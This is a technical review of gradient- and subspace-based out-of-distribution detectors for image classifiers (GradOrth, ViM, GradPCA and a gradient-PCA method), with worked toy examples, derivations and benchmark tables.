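A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of a few given vectors. For example, a plane through the origin is a subspace of three-dimensional space. The orthogonal projection of a vector h onto a subspace is the vector in that subspace closest to h.

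Suppose that k directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, span the subspace, and let S be the matrix with these directions as its columns. The projection is then

Ph = SSᵀh

The product Sᵀh gives the k coordinates of h along the directions, and multiplying by S turns the coordinates back into a vector. The remainder, r = h − Ph, is the residual. It is at right angles to the subspace, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖h‖² = ‖Ph‖² + ‖r‖². The angle α between h and the subspace follows from the same right triangle:

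cos α = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

The cosine is 1 if h lies inside the subspace and 0 if h is at right angles to it. For example, projecting onto the plane of the first two axes sets the third entry to zero. This leaves input A from the toy example unchanged at (3, 1, 0) and moves B from (1, 0, 2) to (1, 0, 0).

### Singular value decomposition

GradOrth chooses its subspace with a singular value decomposition (SVD). Put the feature vectors of n ID images side by side as the columns of a matrix R. The SVD writes this matrix as a product of three others:

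R = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are directions of length 1 in feature space, all at right angles to each other. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. V describes how the individual images combine these directions, and GradOrth does not need it. The square of a singular value is the total squared length of all the feature vectors along the corresponding direction:

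σᵢ² = Σₘ (uᵢᵀhₘ)²

The first direction has the largest such total, and each later direction has the largest total among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first k columns of U span a subspace that retains at least as much of the squared length as any other k-dimensional subspace.

Suppose the in-distribution feature vectors are (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). Their squared lengths add up to 20.25. The first direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, accounts for 16 of this, or 79%. The second, (1, −1, 0)/√2, accounts for another 4, bringing the share to 98.8%. The third axis accounts for the remaining 0.25. Retaining at least 97% therefore requires the first two directions, which span the plane of the first two axes.

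GradOrth does not subtract the mean feature vector first, as principal component analysis would. Features after a ReLU are never negative, so their mean is usually far from zero, and the first direction probably lies close to the direction of that mean.

### The algorithm

GradOrth works as follows:

1. Pick a few ID images per class at random (ten for ImageNet, five for the CIFAR datasets) and run them through the network.
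2. Put their feature vectors into a matrix and compute its SVD.
3. Keep the smallest number of directions that hold at least 97% of the squared length. Store them as S.
4. For a test image, compute the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform target, and take its gradient G with respect to the last layer's weights.
5. Project every row of G onto the subspace, which gives GSSᵀ.
6. Use the L2 norm of the result as the score: S(x) = ‖GSSᵀ‖. A high value indicates an ID image.

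Steps 1 to 3 happen only once, and for ImageNet they use 10,000 images. Using more images makes little difference. Increasing the number from ten to thirty per class left the average FPR95 on ImageNet unchanged at 18.9%, and increasing it from five to forty lowered the CIFAR-100 average only from 33.4% to 32.9%.

The first version of the paper, a preprint by Behpour and colleagues, does not state the target for the loss in step 4. The published version follows the GradNorm detector of Huang, Geng and Li in using a uniform target, which it describes as an "all-one vector". Taken literally, this vector sums to K instead of 1. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is then Kpₖ − 1, which is K times pₖ − 1/K. Every score grows by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

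The method would be different, though, if the formula in the paper's appendix were taken literally. The appendix gives the error vector as the prediction minus the target, which holds only for targets whose entries add up to one. With the all-ones vector as the target, the squared length of this error vector is K − 2 + ‖p‖², which for 1,000 classes always lies between 998 and 999, so the prediction would have almost no influence on the score. The paper links to no code that could show which version was used, but a program that differentiates the stated loss would produce the first result.

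### Why the gradient should lie in the subspace

Behpour and colleagues base the method on a property of gradient descent. The last-layer gradient for one image is the outer product (p − y)hᵀ, so each of its rows is a multiple of that image's feature vector. For a batch of training images, the gradient is the sum of such products:

∂L/∂W = Σₘ (pₘ − yₘ)hₘᵀ

Every row of the gradient is a linear combination of the batch's feature vectors, so an update to the weights stays in the span of the layer's inputs. The same holds for a convolutional layer if we treat each image patch that the filter covers as a separate input.

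The subspace therefore partly reflects how training shaped the weights. Training hardly adjusts the last layer to fit the data in directions where the training features have almost no component. If an image's features point in such directions, the classifier's output depends on weights that the training images did little to shape.

The argument does not prove that OOD images have small projections. The gradient of a test image lies in the span of that image's own features, whether the image is ID or OOD. Its projection is small relative to its length only if those features lie mostly outside the span of the ID features, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Detectors that use only features depend on the same assumption. The features also change as training updates the earlier layers, so the final features need not span the directions of earlier updates.

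Steps 1 to 3 involve no gradients, although the paper's introduction places the useful information in "the gradient subspace of the ID data". For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, S contains directions in a space of 2,048 features, while the last-layer gradient has about two million entries. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) object that nothing formally justifies transferring directions found in the features to the gradients.

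The last-layer gradient is the outer product of an error vector and a feature vector, so its rows lie in the same space as the features. This partly justifies projecting the gradient onto a feature subspace, but GradOrth's projection leaves any gradient unchanged if its rows lie in that subspace, whatever its error vector. If an image had features typical of dogs but an error vector typical of trucks, the projection would leave its gradient unchanged, although no ID image produces that combination. A subspace built from real gradients could exclude it.

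### What the score contains

Substituting the last-layer gradient into step 5 shows what the projection does:

(p − u)hᵀSSᵀ = (p − u)(Ph)ᵀ

Here u is the uniform distribution, and SSᵀ = P. The projection acts only on the features and leaves the error vector alone. The L2 norm of an outer product is the product of the two L2 norms, so the score is

S(x) = ‖p − u‖ · ‖Ph‖

Like GradNorm, GradOrth combines an output factor with a feature factor, but it counts only the part of the feature vector inside the subspace. The score requires only the forward pass and one multiplication by the stored matrix, so the critique of Igoe and colleagues applies in full.

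Behpour and colleagues illustrate their idea with the angle between the gradient and the subspace, where a large angle indicates an OOD image. Dividing the length of the projected gradient by the length of the original gives the cosine of this angle:

cos α = (‖p − u‖ · ‖Ph‖) / (‖p − u‖ · ‖h‖) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

As long as the error vector is not zero, it cancels, so the angle depends only on the features, not on the prediction or the choice of target. GradCon's cosine, by contrast, compares an autoencoder's gradients with their average during training.

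The next table shows these formulas applied to the toy inputs, with the plane of the first two axes as the subspace. The last two columns give GradOrth's score with each target.

| Input | ‖Ph‖ | Cosine | Uniform target | Predicted class as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 3.16 | 1 | 2.19 | 0.39 |
| B (OOD) | 1 | 0.447 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| C (OOD) | 1 | 0.447 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

With the uniform target, GradOrth ranks A first by a wider margin than GradNorm does. A's score is 3.2 times B's, up from 1.3 times, because the projection removes most of B's feature vector. The cosine also separates A from B and C, but it gives B and C the same value because it doesn't use the prediction, which is undecided for C.

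With the predicted class as target, C scores higher than A because its error vector is five times as long, which outweighs A's larger projection. Any threshold that accepts A therefore also accepts C. Readers need the published version's statement about the target to reproduce the method.

Since ‖Ph‖ = ‖h‖ cos α, the score also depends on the length of the feature vector. If B's features were four times as large, (4, 0, 8), with the same prediction, the cosine would still be 0.447, but ‖Ph‖ would rise to 4 and the score to 2.78, above A's 2.19. An OOD image can therefore pass as in-distribution even when its feature vector points mostly outside the subspace, provided the vector is long enough. GradNorm has the same weakness.

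### Results

Behpour and colleagues tested GradOrth on a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet, and on DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. GradOrth's strongest competitors were mostly versions of ASH, which sets most of a layer's activations to zero, adjusts the rest and then usually computes the energy score. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both in percent, for the ResNet-50.

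| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.7 / 90.0 | 59.3 / 85.9 | 64.9 / 82.9 | 53.7 / 86.0 | 58.4 / 86.2 |
| GradNorm | 42.5 / 90.3 | 40.7 / 90.0 | 43.5 / 80.6 | 34.5 / 88.4 | 40.3 / 87.3 |
| ASH-B | 14.2 / 97.3 | 22.1 / 95.1 | 33.5 / 92.3 | 21.2 / 95.5 | 22.7 / 95.1 |
| ASH-S | 11.5 / 97.9 | 28.0 / 94.0 | 39.8 / 91.0 | 11.9 / 97.6 | 22.8 / 95.1 |
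| GradOrth | 11.0 / 98.0 | 19.6 / 95.8 | 33.7 / 91.8 | 11.2 / 98.1 | 18.9 / 95.9 |

The averages for GradOrth differ from the 18.57% and 96.31% listed in the paper's main results. The four entries there average 18.88% and 95.90%, and the appendix of the published version gives these correct figures for the same experiment. The CIFAR-10 average has a similar error in the other direction. The paper lists an FPR95 of 12.34%, but the six entries average 12.01%. Neither correction changes the ranking of the detectors.

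GradOrth halved GradNorm's average FPR95 on ImageNet. Its lead over ASH was much smaller and depended on the OOD set. On iNaturalist, it beat ASH-S by only half a percentage point.

The table below gives the average FPR95 for all four networks. It includes a version of GradOrth that averages the projected gradient norms of all layers and another that skips the SVD.

| ID data and network | Best competitor | All layers | Without SVD | GradOrth |
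|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.7 (ASH-B) | 20.4 | 32.7 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 31.6 (DICE with ReAct) | 29.2 | 38.6 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 15.1 (ASH-S) | 13.2 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 41.4 (ASH-S) | 34.8 | 41.4 | 33.4 |

On CIFAR-100, most of GradOrth's eight-point lead over ASH-S comes from one OOD set, the scene photographs from Places. GradOrth accepted 48.6% of them, and ASH-S accepted 85.9%. On the other five sets, GradOrth averaged 30.3% and ASH-S 32.5%. GradNorm and ExGrad also did comparatively well on Places, with an FPR95 of 57.1% and 53.5%, while every other detector in the comparison was above 77%. The Mahalanobis score, which uses features alone, beat GradOrth on SVHN and on the resized LSUN and iSUN photographs, three of the six sets.

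GradOrth did worse with all layers than with only the last layer on every network, by one to two points. The all-layer version is the only one in which gradients could contribute something new, but its average over layers is as crude a summary as GradNorm's sum.

Near-OOD images remained difficult. The next table gives FPR95 and then AUROC for the two CIFAR datasets tested against each other.

| ID → OOD | Network | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | GradOrth |
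|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 66.7 / 86.4 | 58.0 / 85.8 | 58.4 / 88.2 | 54.7 / 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 59.7 / 89.3 | 46.9 / 90.2 | 85.5 / 58.5 | 41.7 / 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 80.9 / 77.1 | 81.3 / 77.2 | 79.8 / 77.5 | 80.4 / 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 81.1 / 75.9 | 83.2 / 74.2 | 92.3 / 60.1 | 78.6 / 77.5 |

GradOrth performed best of the four with CIFAR-10 as ID data. With CIFAR-100, it performed about as well as MSP on the ResNet and slightly better on the DenseNet, but it still accepted roughly four out of five OOD images.

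Behpour and colleagues also repeated the DomainNet experiment from *Generalized ODIN*, which separates new classes from new styles. On photographs of new classes, where ODIN and DeConf-C had scored below MSP, GradOrth had an AUROC of 79.3%, about four points above MSP. On sketches of the training classes, it scored 86.2%. The figures for the other detectors come from the earlier paper, so differences between the trained networks may account for part of the gap.

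### What the ablations leave open

GradOrth does not include an ablation that isolates the feature subspace. Such an ablation would compare the full product with scores that use ‖Ph‖ alone and the cosine alone. Without it, how much the error vector contributes to GradOrth's results is unknown.

Without SVD, GradOrth projects the gradient onto the span of all the sampled feature vectors. For ImageNet, these are 10,000 vectors in a space with at most 2,048 dimensions, so they probably span all or nearly all of it. Projecting onto the entire space changes nothing, so the score would be ‖p − u‖ · ‖h‖, which is GradNorm with the L2 norm. In that case, the 14-point drop in FPR95 that SVD gives on the ResNet-50 comes from the feature term, where ‖Ph‖ replaces ‖h‖. This is good evidence that the subspace is useful.

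On CIFAR-100, the size of the subspace hardly matters. FPR95 was 33.5% when the directions held 80% of the squared length, 33.4% at 90% and 33.4% at 97%, but 41.4% without the SVD. The directions that hold the last 3% therefore seem to cause most of the increase in FPR95. OOD images presumably have larger components along these directions than ID images do, and removing the components lowers the OOD images' scores.

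Behpour and colleagues found that L2 worked best for GradOrth, and they argue that it suits the length of a projection. Huang and colleagues had found that GradNorm did far better with L1. If GradOrth without SVD is GradNorm with the L2 norm, it should be much worse than ordinary GradNorm, but it was almost eight points better, at 32.7% compared with 40.3%. The two groups used different networks, which may explain the conflict, but the version without SVD may also compute something other than a plain projection.

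### Subspace detectors that use only the forward pass

OOD detectors used feature subspaces before GradOrth. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier detector, NuSA, that scores an image by the cosine ‖Ph‖/‖h‖. GradOrth's angle uses the same formula with a different subspace, while NuSA uses the span of the rows of the weight matrix W. The component of h orthogonal to that span has no effect on the logits, because W maps it to zero. An image can therefore change drastically while the classifier stays confident, if its features change only in that component. On one ImageNet classifier, this cosine alone reached an AUROC of 95.5% on Textures.

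ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines a feature subspace with the logits. It works as follows:

1. Move the origin of the feature space to the point o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. Measured from there, the logits no longer need the constants b.
2. Find the directions that hold most of the squared length of the shifted features, using 200,000 training images. Keep 1,000 directions if there are more than 1,500 features, and 512 otherwise.
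3. For a test image, compute the length of the residual r outside this subspace.
4. Multiply it by a constant α, chosen so that α‖r‖ has the same mean over training images as the largest logit.
5. Treat α‖r‖ as the logit of an extra "OOD" class, and use the softmax probability of this class to flag the image.

The scaling in step 4 is necessary because softmax is very sensitive to the size of its inputs. Ranking images by the probability in step 5 is equivalent to using a simple difference, here with the sign chosen so that higher means ID:

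S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) − α‖r‖

The first term is the energy score, and the second penalizes features outside the subspace. In the toy example, the residual has length 0 for A and 2 for B and C. If α is 1 and the energy scores are 5 for A and B and 4 for C, the ViM scores are 5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C.

ViM and GradOrth use nearly the same inputs: the features, the outputs and a stored subspace. GradOrth multiplies an output factor by the length of the feature vector's component inside the subspace, while ViM starts from the energy and subtracts the length of the component outside it. Lengthening the feature vector without changing its direction or the prediction always raises GradOrth's score, but it also raises the amount ViM subtracts. ViM's score also depends on the absolute level of the logits, which does not affect GradOrth or GradNorm.

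Wang and colleagues tested ViM and its two terms on a 101-layer ResNetv2 trained on ImageNet. Their OOD sets include OpenImage-O, which contains 17,632 photographs that people checked individually, and ImageNet-O, which was selected to fool OOD detectors. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.4 / 84.8 | 73.9 / 81.1 | 75.0 / 84.5 | 96.4 / 63.6 | 79.7 / 78.5 |
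| Residual | 67.9 / 80.6 | 11.2 / 97.7 | 80.4 / 76.8 | 65.5 / 81.6 | 56.2 / 84.1 |
| ViM | 44.0 / 91.5 | 4.7 / 98.9 | 55.7 / 89.3 | 61.5 / 83.9 | 41.5 / 90.9 |

The combination beat each of its two terms alone on every set. The residual works very well on Textures, where it is largest on average, and poorly on iNaturalist, where it is smallest. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor iNaturalist result to the residual containing no information about individual classes, which matters for telling similar species apart. GradOrth lacks this kind of comparison, which shows what the subspace and the outputs each achieve alone.

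Behpour and colleagues did not compare GradOrth with ViM. The published figures for the two methods are not fairly comparable either, because the networks differ and Wang and colleagues removed four Textures categories that overlap with ImageNet.

Seleznova and colleagues compared GradOrth with two other feature-only subspace detectors. Revisited PCA combines a rescaled reconstruction error with the energy score, and Kernel PCA applies a non-linear transformation to the features before finding the subspace. For each ID dataset, they tested one network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and one trained only on the ID data. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent.

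| ID data | Training | Energy | GradOrth | Revisited PCA | Kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 58.4 | 31.8 | 30.1 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID data only | 66.0 | 68.8 | 60.4 | 57.8 |
| ImageNet | Pretrained | 77.8 | 95.9 | 64.4 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet | ID data only | 56.6 | 35.0 | 44.8 | 60.1 |

Both feature-only detectors beat GradOrth on three of the four networks. On the fourth, the ImageNet network without pretraining, GradOrth beat both by about 10 points or more. Its results also varied far more than the original experiments suggest. On the pretrained ImageNet network, it accepted 95.9% of the OOD images, slightly more than the 95% expected from random scores, although its AUROC of 66.1% was still above chance. Pretraining alone does not explain the failure, since GradOrth did much better with it on CIFAR-100.

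## Principal components of the full gradient, 2023 to 2026

GradOrth takes its subspace from feature vectors and projects only the last layer's gradient, so its score can be computed from the forward pass alone. A detector can instead build the subspace from the main directions of variation among the weight gradients. If it includes gradients from earlier layers, it also uses backpropagated errors, which the forward pass does not compute.

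Wu and colleagues do this with all of a network's weights. GradPCA, from Seleznova and colleagues, works with any set of weights, but its default version uses only the last layer, so it again requires only the forward pass.

### A gradient with millions of entries

The 18-layer ResNet that Wu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 11.17 million weights, so the gradient for one image has as many entries. Storing the gradients of all 50,000 training images would take more than two terabytes at four bytes per number. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally starts from a covariance matrix with one row and one column per weight, which for this network would have about 125 trillion entries.

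In very high dimensions, the distances between points also tend to become similar, so they provide little information for a nearest-neighbour search.

Both methods assume that the gradients of ID images vary mainly along a few directions. Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that training moves the weights mostly within a small subspace and that low-rank weight changes are enough to fine-tune a large model.

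### Extracting the components

Wu and colleagues avoid choosing a target for the loss by differentiating the energy, −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), with respect to the weights:

∇E = −Σₖ pₖ ∇fₖ

This is the negative of the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For the last layer it equals −phᵀ. It contains p where the cross-entropy gradient has p − y, so it does not vanish when the prediction is confident. Because the probabilities add up to one, its L1 norm is ‖h‖₁ for any p, and p affects only how the gradient is distributed over the classes.

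The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the energy gradient for all the weights.
2. Subtract the mean gradient of the training images and divide each entry by its typical size over those images.
3. Find the K directions along which the training gradients vary most.
4. Represent each image by its K coordinates along these directions.

The division in step 2 simplifies the scaling in the Fisher kernel by using only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Wu and colleagues left out this division for two of their four CIFAR-10 networks because it involved too many infinite values.

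Step 3 uses power iteration, which never stores the covariance matrix. Let G be the matrix with one training gradient per row. The algorithm starts with K random directions, multiplies them by G and then by Gᵀ, makes them perpendicular to each other, and repeats. Each round stretches the directions most along the axes where the gradients vary most, so they gradually turn towards the principal components. Automatic differentiation can compute both products one batch at a time, so G doesn't need to be stored either.

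Finding 200 principal components for the 18-layer ResNet took 14 hours on four graphics cards. Using the average gradient of each class as a direction instead took about 22 seconds. This method relies on images of the same class having similar gradients. Wu and colleagues used it for their largest CIFAR-10 network and for all their ImageNet networks, where 1,000 classes give 1,000 directions.

The next table compares the subspaces on the 18-layer ResNet. Reconstruction error is the length of a gradient's component outside the subspace, divided by the length of the whole gradient. FPR95 is an average over four OOD sets, using the distance to nearby training gradients as the score.

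| Subspace | Directions | Reconstruction error, ID test images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 10 | 0.68 | 39.1 |
| Principal components | 10 | 0.62 | 36.1 |
| Principal components | 200 | 0.08 | 21.6 |

The same nearest-neighbour score on ordinary feature vectors had an FPR95 of 27.6%. Gradients did better than features here only with 200 components, and did considerably worse with ten class averages. Based on the squared reconstruction error, the class averages miss about 46% of the squared length of a typical ID test gradient.

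SVHN images had a reconstruction error of 0.87 in the 200-dimensional subspace, compared with 0.08 for CIFAR-10 test images. This large difference suggests using the error as a score. Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the part of the gradient outside the subspace from the lengths of the full and projected gradients, which take little computation once the gradient is available. Wu and colleagues nevertheless considered this approach too computationally demanding in such a high-dimensional space.

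### Existing detectors on reduced gradients

Wu and colleagues feed the K coordinates to existing detectors in place of the feature vector. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores work on the coordinates directly. MSP, energy and ReAct need class outputs, so for these Wu and colleagues train a small linear classifier on the coordinates of labelled training images. On ImageNet, this classifier reached 74.2% accuracy with gradients from a ResNet-50, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet-50 itself, so the 1,000 coordinates preserved most of the class information.

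The table gives the FPR95 in percent for this ResNet-50, first with features and then with reduced gradients. The last column is the average over the other three OOD sets.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Without Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.8 → 42.2 | 68.6 → 67.8 | 71.6 → 0.0 | 66.1 → 19.5 | 64.8 → 32.4 | 62.5 → 43.2 |
| Energy | 53.9 → 28.8 | 58.3 → 67.5 | 65.4 → 0.0 | 52.3 → 15.3 | 57.5 → 27.9 | 54.8 → 37.2 |
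| ReAct | 19.5 → 19.9 | 24.1 → 45.3 | 33.5 → 0.0 | 45.7 → 26.9 | 30.7 → 23.0 | 29.8 → 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.9 → 42.8 | 70.5 → 87.0 | 76.3 → 33.1 | 14.6 → 10.9 | 56.3 → 43.4 | 49.6 → 46.9 |

The perfect results on Places are hard to believe. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many Places images contain objects from ImageNet classes, and a good detector should accept many of these images. SUN also consists of scene photographs, yet the same detectors did poorly on it. Wu and colleagues interpret the result as a large difference between the two datasets in gradient space, but a difference in how the images were stored or resized seems at least as likely. With Places excluded, ReAct, the best feature-based detector in this test, did slightly worse with reduced gradients.

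Results on two other ImageNet networks are more convincing. On MobileNetV2, the best gradient version had an average FPR95 of 43.2%, compared with 50.1% for the best feature version. On a vision transformer, the figures were 23.8% and 29.2%. The gradient version was better on all four OOD sets on both networks, so the gain does not depend on Places alone.

In the cleanest comparison on CIFAR-10, computing nearest-neighbour scores on gradients instead of features lowered the average FPR95 on all four networks. It fell from 56.4% to 36.8% on MobileNetV2 but by only 0.4 to 6 points on the other three. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the 18-layer ResNet's FPR95 fell from 48.0% to 41.3%, and its AUROC rose from 90.5% to 91.5%.

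Adding the feature and gradient scores worked slightly better than using either alone. On the four main CIFAR-10 tests with the 18-layer ResNet, the sum had an FPR95 of 20.2%, compared with 21.6% for gradients and 27.6% for features.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that features sometimes work better than gradients. ReAct's result on SUN is one example. Another is the Mahalanobis score, which has an AUROC of 64.1% on ImageNet features and 49.3% on ImageNet gradients.

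### The neural tangent kernel

GradPCA bases its subspace on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity of two images by the inner product of their gradients. For a network with a single output f and weights w, it is

Θ(x₁, x₂) = ∇f(x₁) · ∇f(x₂)

The kernel describes how training on one image affects the output for another. If a small step of size η changes the weights in the direction that raises f(x₂), the output for x₁ changes by approximately η · Θ(x₁, x₂). When the gradients of f(x₁) and f(x₂) are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the output for x₁.

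In a fully connected layer, each image's gradient is the outer product δaᵀ of the backpropagated error δ and the layer's input activations a. The inner product of two such gradients splits into two factors, so the kernel is a sum over layers:

Θ(x₁, x₂) = Σₗ (δₗ(x₁) · δₗ(x₂)) × (aₗ(x₁) · aₗ(x₂))

Only the first factor, which compares the errors, requires backpropagation.

During training, the kernel tends to adapt to the task, which is called NTK alignment. In a classifier, pairs of images from the same class end up with large kernel values and pairs from different classes with small ones. A gradient step on one photograph of a dog then mostly changes the outputs for other dogs. When the training images are sorted by class, a plot of the kernel matrix has bright square blocks along the diagonal.

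With perfect alignment, every image in a class would have the same gradient, and the gradients of all ID images would span at most one direction per class. In real networks, the alignment is only partial. Wu and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on ImageNet between a test image's gradient and the average gradient of its class. Two random vectors in such a large space would have a cosine near zero.

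### GradPCA

If the gradients gather around their class means, PCA on these means should find roughly the same subspace as PCA on all the training gradients. Seleznova and colleagues turn this into a detector that works as follows:

1. Choose a single output f and a set of weights.
2. Average the gradients of the training images in each class, which gives one vector per class. Subtract the overall mean from each.
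3. Compute the inner products of these C centred vectors. This gives a C × C matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues as the huge covariance matrix of the class means.
4. Use its eigenvectors to combine the class means into principal components, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.
5. For a test image, subtract the overall mean from the gradient to get g, and project g onto the subspace.
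6. Use the cosine ‖Pg‖/‖g‖ as the score. A high value indicates an ID image.

Suppose there are two classes and three weights, and the class-mean gradients are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The overall mean is (2, 2, 0), so the centred means are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Their matrix of inner products is

```
[  2  -2 ]
[ -2   2 ]
```

Its eigenvalues are 4 and 0, so the only principal component is (1, −1, 0)/√2. A test image with the gradient (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 2) after centring. This vector has length √6 and its projection has length √2, so the score is √2/√6 ≈ 0.58. An image with the gradient (4, 1, 0) becomes (2, −1, 0) and scores 0.95.

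The test gradient g = (3, 1, 2) has the same projection onto the subspace as the first class mean, (3, 1, 0). A detector that uses only coordinates inside the subspace, like the method of Wu and colleagues, cannot separate them. GradPCA separates them because the part of g outside the subspace makes g longer and lowers the cosine.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the cosine. An ID image halfway between the classes has a centred gradient close to zero, so small deviations determine its score. Because the cosine ignores length, a gradient very far out along the principal component still scores 1.

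Directions outside the main subspace can matter for features too. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy* that the signal separating ID from OOD images often lies in the low-variance directions that PCA detectors discard.

### When such a detector can work

Seleznova and colleagues also analyse spectral detectors in general, which apply PCA to a representation φ(x) of the input, such as the logits, the features or a gradient. Let S be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over ID inputs. In their first theorem, they prove that if φ is continuous at x and φ(x) has a component outside the range of S, then x must be OOD.

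If ID inputs had a nonzero component in some direction with positive probability, the average squared length along that direction would be positive. ID inputs therefore have no component in a direction outside the range of S, except in cases with probability zero, which continuity rules out. In this theorem, "OOD" has a stricter meaning than usual and covers only inputs where the ID distribution has zero density.

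The guarantee works in only one direction, because an input whose representation lies entirely inside the subspace may be ID or OOD. If ID data fills the whole representation space, no input can fall outside the subspace and the detector cannot flag anything. A second theorem shows that detection requires the rank of S to be smaller than the dimension of the space that all possible inputs span.

PCA on logits is a poor choice because a classifier with C classes learns to produce a different large logit for each class, so ID images fill all C dimensions. Final features often have many more dimensions than there are classes, which can leave room for OOD images, although OOD images won't necessarily fall there. Seleznova and colleagues expect gradients to leave even more room and to be harder for an adversary to imitate.

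In practice, one can only estimate S. A third theorem allows an estimation error of at most ε, provided the true S has rank C. Let λ be its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. An input is then certain to be OOD if the squared cosine is below

1 − 2ε/(λ − ε)

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.78. If ε reaches a third of λ, the limit falls to zero and the theorem cannot certify any input. The rank-C assumption is also strong. In the ResNet of Wu and colleagues, class averages did not capture nearly half of the squared length of ordinary test gradients. The comparison is only indirect, because those gradients covered all layers and were scaled differently. Still, the theorems are more useful for explaining what GradPCA needs than for guaranteeing its decisions on real networks.

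### What the default version computes

By default, GradPCA takes the gradient of the output f with respect to the last layer's weights, which makes the gradient easy to write out. The paper defines f as the largest logit in one place and as the average of all logits in another.

If f is the largest logit, its gradient is e_c hᵀ, a matrix whose row for the predicted class c contains the feature vector and whose other rows are zero. The kernel of two images is h₁ · h₂ if they have the same predicted class and zero otherwise. The block pattern therefore follows from the choice of output and layer, without any adaptation during training. Ignoring the centring, and assuming that the classifier labels the training images correctly and that GradPCA keeps all the components, the score is

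S(x) ≈ |h · μ_c| / (‖h‖ ‖μ_c‖)

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of the predicted class. It is the cosine between the image's features and that mean. If the mean is (3, 1, 0) in the toy example with inputs A, B and C, their scores are 1, 0.42 and 0.14, which is the right order.

If f is the average logit, every row of the gradient is h/C. GradPCA then reduces to running PCA on the class-mean features and taking the cosine between the centred feature vector and the resulting subspace.

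The critique by Igoe and colleagues applies in both cases, because the forward pass supplies all the information used. An adversary who can imitate an ID image's features also reproduces its last-layer gradient. The theoretical advantage of a larger space depends on using gradients from earlier layers.

### Memory and time

GradPCA stores up to one gradient vector per class. Seleznova and colleagues put the maximum storage at 78 MB for CIFAR-100 and 7.5 GB for ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet, counting only the last layer. The 1,000 mean feature vectors that determine the ImageNet class-mean gradients would take about 8 MB. Storing 1,000 directions for all 25.56 million weights of the ResNet-50 that Wu and colleagues used would take about 100 GB at four bytes per number.

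Computing the class means took about 2 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 90 minutes for ImageNet on one graphics card. At test time, GradPCA processed 2,654 CIFAR-10 images per second on a 50-layer ResNet, almost as many as MSP. On ImageNet it processed 103 to 128 images per second, compared with about 460 to 475 for MSP. The method of Wu and colleagues took about 0.7 seconds per image on different hardware. The backward pass took nearly all of that time, and projecting the gradient took less than a millisecond.

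### Results and the effect of pretraining

For each dataset, Seleznova and colleagues tested one public network pretrained on ImageNet-21k and one trained only on the ID data, for a total of six networks. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. GAIA-A is one of two versions of GAIA.

| ID data | Training | GradPCA | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Energy | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
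| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained | 96.0 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 78.0 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ID data only | 92.9 | 94.1 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 94.0 | 92.2 | 90.7 | 85.5 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID data only | 86.0 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet | Pretrained | 82.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 67.6 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet | ID data only | 90.2 | 61.3 | 43.6 | 83.9 | 87.9 |

GradPCA's main strength is consistency. It averages 90.2% over the six networks, and the next best method in this table, nearest neighbours, averages 83.9%. Kernel PCA, which uses only features, beat GradPCA on both CIFAR-100 networks, with 95.4% and 87.7%, but reached only about 79% on each ImageNet network.

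Seleznova and colleagues also ran the method of Wu and colleagues on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. Its AUROC was between 73.6% and 87.9%, below GradPCA's on all four networks. With Places as the out-of-distribution dataset, its FPR95 was 84.0% and 71.0% on the two ImageNet networks, compared with zero in the original ResNet-50 experiment.

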